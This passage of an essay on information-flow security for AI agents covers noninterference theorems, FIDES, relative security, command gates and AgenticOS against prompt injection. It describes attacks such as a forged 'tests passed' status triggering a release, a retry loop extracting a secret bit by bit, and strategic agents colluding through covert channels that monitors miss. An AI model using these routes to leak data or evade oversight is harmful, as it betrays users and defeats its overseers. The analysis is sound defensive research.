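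Lampson's rules can also be applied in reverse, to keep an attacker's influence out of an agent. Under total isolation, the agent reads nothing an outsider has influenced. Under transitivity, a program that summarises outsiders' text for the agent is also untrusted. Under masking, someone on the user's side determines each value the agent acts on, for example by running the project's own tests on a server that contributors can't alter.

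The reversal isn't exact, though. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves incorrect results as evidence. A misled agent is often closer to the second case. The attack on Cline, for example, left a program that users hadn't asked for on their machines, where anyone could find it. Small amounts of influence may therefore be easier to tolerate than small leaks, at least when someone can notice the resulting action and undo it.

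Lampson also thought that there was no general technical solution to a program doing its work badly, short of certifying the program. The same applies to agents. An agent that no outsider can influence may still misread its own logs, so removing an attacker's influence doesn't make the agent's actions correct.

Secrecy and integrity also differ slightly in their mathematics. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) expresses both in a logic of what different parties can know and do. Violations of its secrecy definition concern the secret cause at the start of an information flow, while violations of its integrity definition concern the trusted effect at the end. This difference made one integrity property hard to mirror. The paper therefore adds a second definition of integrity that copies the secrecy formula with the roles swapped, so proofs about secrecy carry over by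 symmetry.

### The 1985 decision to tolerate small leaks

The US Department of Defense accepted small leaks in its criteria for evaluating secure computers. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared on 15 August 1983. The December 1985 version included these guidelines for covert channels:

| Maximum rate of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
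| 100 bits per second or more | High, since many older terminals ran at about this speed |
| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record the channel's use, where possible |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |

Some channels were left open because closing them could make the whole computer too slow. But at one bit per second, a channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes.

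Limits on bits per second are even less suited to incoming influence. A contributor who determines one build result an hour controls about 0.0003 bits per second, far below every threshold in the table, but can still forge the one "pass" that triggers a release.

### Why the last bit is hard to remove

Suppose a signal determines an agent's action, and an attacker can give the signal any value in a set S. The attacker's influence, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different actions the attacker can cause. If two values in S lead to different actions, that number is at least two, so the influence is at least one bit. The influence is zero only if every value in S leads to the same action, either because the agent ignores the differences between the values or because someone has secured the source so that S contains a single value.

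Millen (1987) describes models of secrecy built on the same idea, in which information has flowed if one user can deduce anything about another user's input by observing the output.

The one-bit minimum assumes that the agent always responds to a given signal in the same way. Randomness in the model's answers can lower the minimum below one bit, but not to zero if the attacker can produce two signals and the agent is more likely to take some action after one than after the other.

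For a build agent, some of this influence is desirable. A contributor's bug fix should make the tests pass, and the agent should respond when it does. Human approval doesn't remove the influence entirely, because the contributor can still affect whether the agent asks for approval.

The argument applies to each action separately, so designers can remove a contributor's influence over some actions even if it remains over others. For example, a contributor can have one bit of influence over whether the agent starts a repair but none over whether it emails the project's passwords, if software forbids that email regardless of the build result.

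### What a noninterference theorem guarantees

A system has noninterference if changing its untrusted inputs doesn't change its trusted outputs. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a version of this property for agents. They define a small programming language, LLMbda, in which a program can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Their theorem covers every program in the language, and they checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

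LLMbda attaches labels such as "untrusted" and "secret" to data and conversations. A release agent written in the language might handle a contributor's test status as follows:

1. The status arrives with the label "untrusted".
2. The program chooses a branch according to whether the status is "pass". Everything it computes inside that branch also becomes untrusted, even if none of it contains the contributor's text.
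3. The publishing tool accepts only trusted input, so it refuses the request and the program stops.

The contributor can't make this agent publish anything, because the agent never publishes based on the status. To allow automatic releases, the designer has to add an explicit step, called endorsement, that relabels the status as trusted. That step restores the contributor's one bit of influence, but a reviewer can see exactly where the designer accepted it. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data in this way leaves the separate guarantee about secrets intact.

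The theorem is termination-insensitive, which means untrusted data may still affect whether the program finishes. In the example, a contributor who sends "pass" makes the program stop with an error, while "fail" may let it finish normally.

Garby and colleagues also bound the size of this gap. Suppose two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of each trusted outcome q in the two runs, and let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that each run never finishes. Then

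½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

The left side measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the distance is at most 0.03. If both always finish, the distance is zero, and the attacker's choice of input does not affect the trusted outcomes.

Leaking one bit per run is more serious if something keeps rerunning the program. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL runs its checks inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing monitors for leaks. An attacker could use the loop to extract an entire secret, one bit per attempt. With twenty well-chosen yes/no questions, the attacker could find a bank balance of up to about a million dollars, to the nearest dollar.

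They also found a gap in CaMeL's labels. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. In their example, the variable "rich" starts as true, and the program sets it to false unless an account balance exceeds a threshold. If the balance is above the threshold, the program skips that line, so "rich" keeps its public label and the program can email the answer to an attacker. The same gap could presumably let an untrusted status alter a value that still carries a trusted label.

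On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, which halve CaMeL's completion rate. The theorem guarantees that labels follow the data correctly, but a person still has to decide which data starts out untrusted and what each tool may accept.

### The weaker property behind FIDES

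Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for FIDES, so they proved a weaker property called explicit secrecy. (Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but Costa and colleagues' paper claims only the weaker property.)

Explicit secrecy is defined for one sequence of actions, whose combined effect on the stored data we call g. If two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, look the same to an observer, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look the same. This stops the agent from copying a secret into a place the observer can see, but it doesn't cover what the observer learns from the agent's choice of one sequence over another.

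Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result, looks up a clinic's opening hours if the result is positive, and does nothing otherwise. The lookup contains no medical data, so each sequence satisfies the definition by itself, but anyone who sees the lookup learns that the result was positive. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and it does not cover information carried by timing or the length of network messages.

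A direct integrity version of explicit secrecy would have the same gap, because it would not cover a status that selects an action without supplying any of its details. FIDES handles some of these cases with a separate policy that permits a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its details come from trusted data. The exception for yes/no values, described earlier, can still let one bit through.

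Policies like this one block a lot of legitimate work. With GPT-4o and no attack, enforcing the policies cut a basic agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. FIDES, which can keep untrusted data hidden from the planner, completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks under enforcement.

Correct labels are just as important. One banking task tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the agent judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount without reading the description, so FIDES treated the decision as trusted and allowed the change. Amounts counted as trusted because no attack in the benchmark planted text in that field. But anyone who could make a large payment appear in the account could presumably trigger the password change without planting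 any text.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores planted text

A third kind of theorem allows for the influence that a task needs and concerns only what planted instructions add. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same fixed plan under the same software checks, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

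Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who plants "send your calendar" learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed, so the agent passes the relative test. It would fail noninterference even without an attack, because its replies depend on private data. If planted text can also make the agent send a password reset code, the agent fails both tests.

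The main theorem covers a simple defence in which software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could make the agent call, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If the software withdraws them later, the model may obey the text before they are gone. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

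It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Timing can reveal private information even when Alice approves the exact wording of a reply. If some private data matches the approved reply, planted text can make the agent send the reply one step early, and an attacker who notices this learns that the two match.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a similar result for integrity. For runs that never end, the proof also assumes that the model can't keep following planted text forever. Agents that query a quarantined model need separate proofs, because withdrawing tools doesn't stop an attacker's answer from reaching a call that the plan already contains.

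A forged "tests passed" would probably not count as a violation under this approach. The reference agent would read the same status and publish the same code, which the plan already allows.

### When a limit on bits doesn't limit harm

Schroeder de Witt argues that a small channel can still do great harm if the sender and receiver both reason strategically. An ordinary program wouldn't necessarily leak the most damaging part of a customer's file, but a strategic agent can work out which fact would do the most harm, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the receiver can work out the same thing, the two agents don't need the channel to agree on a subject, so one bit is enough to send the answer. He calls this the strategic confinement problem.

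The limit on capacity remains correct, but a limit on harm no longer follows from it. For that conclusion, a security argument also has to establish at least one of three conditions:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The third condition can be very hard to meet. If a yes/no fact is true of only 1% of customers, its entropy is about 0.08 bits, so even a capacity of a tenth of a bit would be too much. Ordinary capacity limits work better when the harm is spread across a long record, such as a full medical history.

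Schroeder de Witt supports this with reasoning and earlier research, not a new experiment. He acknowledges that other researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker, and Moskowitz and Kang addressed a related problem in 1994 with their small message criterion. He also expects capable agents to build covert channels that monitors can't detect. That prediction depends on strong assumptions about what the agents share, and some of the evidence he cites about current models is preliminary.

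His argument concerns secrets passing between agents that work together against a customer, so applying it to incoming signals is an inference. A build agent isn't working with the attacker, but it doesn't have to be, because its plan already connects "pass" with a release, and contributors to an open-source project can often read that plan. The contributor is also a strategic sender. The first two conditions would therefore usually fail, and meeting the third would mean leaving the contributor less than one bit of influence over the release.

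A forged status is in one respect easier to defend against than a leaked fact, because it can select only an action that the agent's plan or tools allow, while a leaked fact can be used in ways the customer never foresaw.

### Fixed rules for what an agent may do

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) are more confident. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, they argue that fixed rules enforced by ordinary software are sufficient for authorisation, which means controlling which actions an agent may take. In their design, the model can only propose an action from a finite list. The command gate, a program with no language model, checks the proposal against a policy. Another trusted program carries out the action only if the gate allows it.

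Bhattarai and Vu's theorem guarantees that nothing the model writes can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the policy denies. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that every action passes through the gate and that the gate applies the policy correctly. People then have to verify only a fairly small set of ordinary programs instead of a language model. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can't give the same guarantee, because the model receives no unforgeable record of where each piece of text came from.

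The objection they take most seriously is that good policies are very hard to write, since no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe. They reply that the gate only has to enforce rules people have chosen, and that those rules can be cautious. They propose that a successful system should lose less than 10% of its task success rate. The FIDES tests showed much larger losses, which suggests this target is ambitious.

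Bhattarai and Vu don't claim that the gate prevents all harm. For example, a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. The gate's decision may also depend on context, which could include a forged status. If the policy allows a release whenever the tests pass, an attacker who forges a passing status can change the gate's decision without influencing any model.

### Keeping the remaining channels small

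*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that also checks every outside action, but acknowledges that some covert channels will remain. A compromised agent could send information through when it makes requests, how long its outputs are, whether it makes a call, or which of several acceptable phrasings it uses.

The system would release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, restrict sensitive outputs to templates and limit how often the agent can act. These limits are meant to leave only slow channels that engineers can model and monitor. Zhao and colleagues describe the design but do not measure how much information would still get through.

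This is a reasonable way to stop an agent from leaking a whole database, but it doesn't solve the problem Schroeder de Witt describes, because a slow channel can still deliver one decisive bit.

These approaches seem to conflict partly because they address different questions. The table shows each one applied to an agent that publishes code when it reads "tests passed".

| Approach | Question it answers | Effect on a forged "tests passed" |
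|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Can untrusted data affect this trusted result at all? | Blocks the release, unless the designer endorses the status |
| Relative security | What do planted instructions add to the task? | Probably finds no violation |
| Command gate | Can the agent take an action that the policy denies? | Allows the release if the policy permits it after a pass |
| Small, monitored channels | How much information can get through, and how fast? | Lets the bit through, possibly with a delay |
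| Strategic confinement | How much harm can the remaining bits do? | Counts the full harm of publishing the code |

Only noninterference is enough on its own to stop the release, because it keeps the agent from acting on the status. Maintainers who want automatic releases therefore have to make the status harder to forge.
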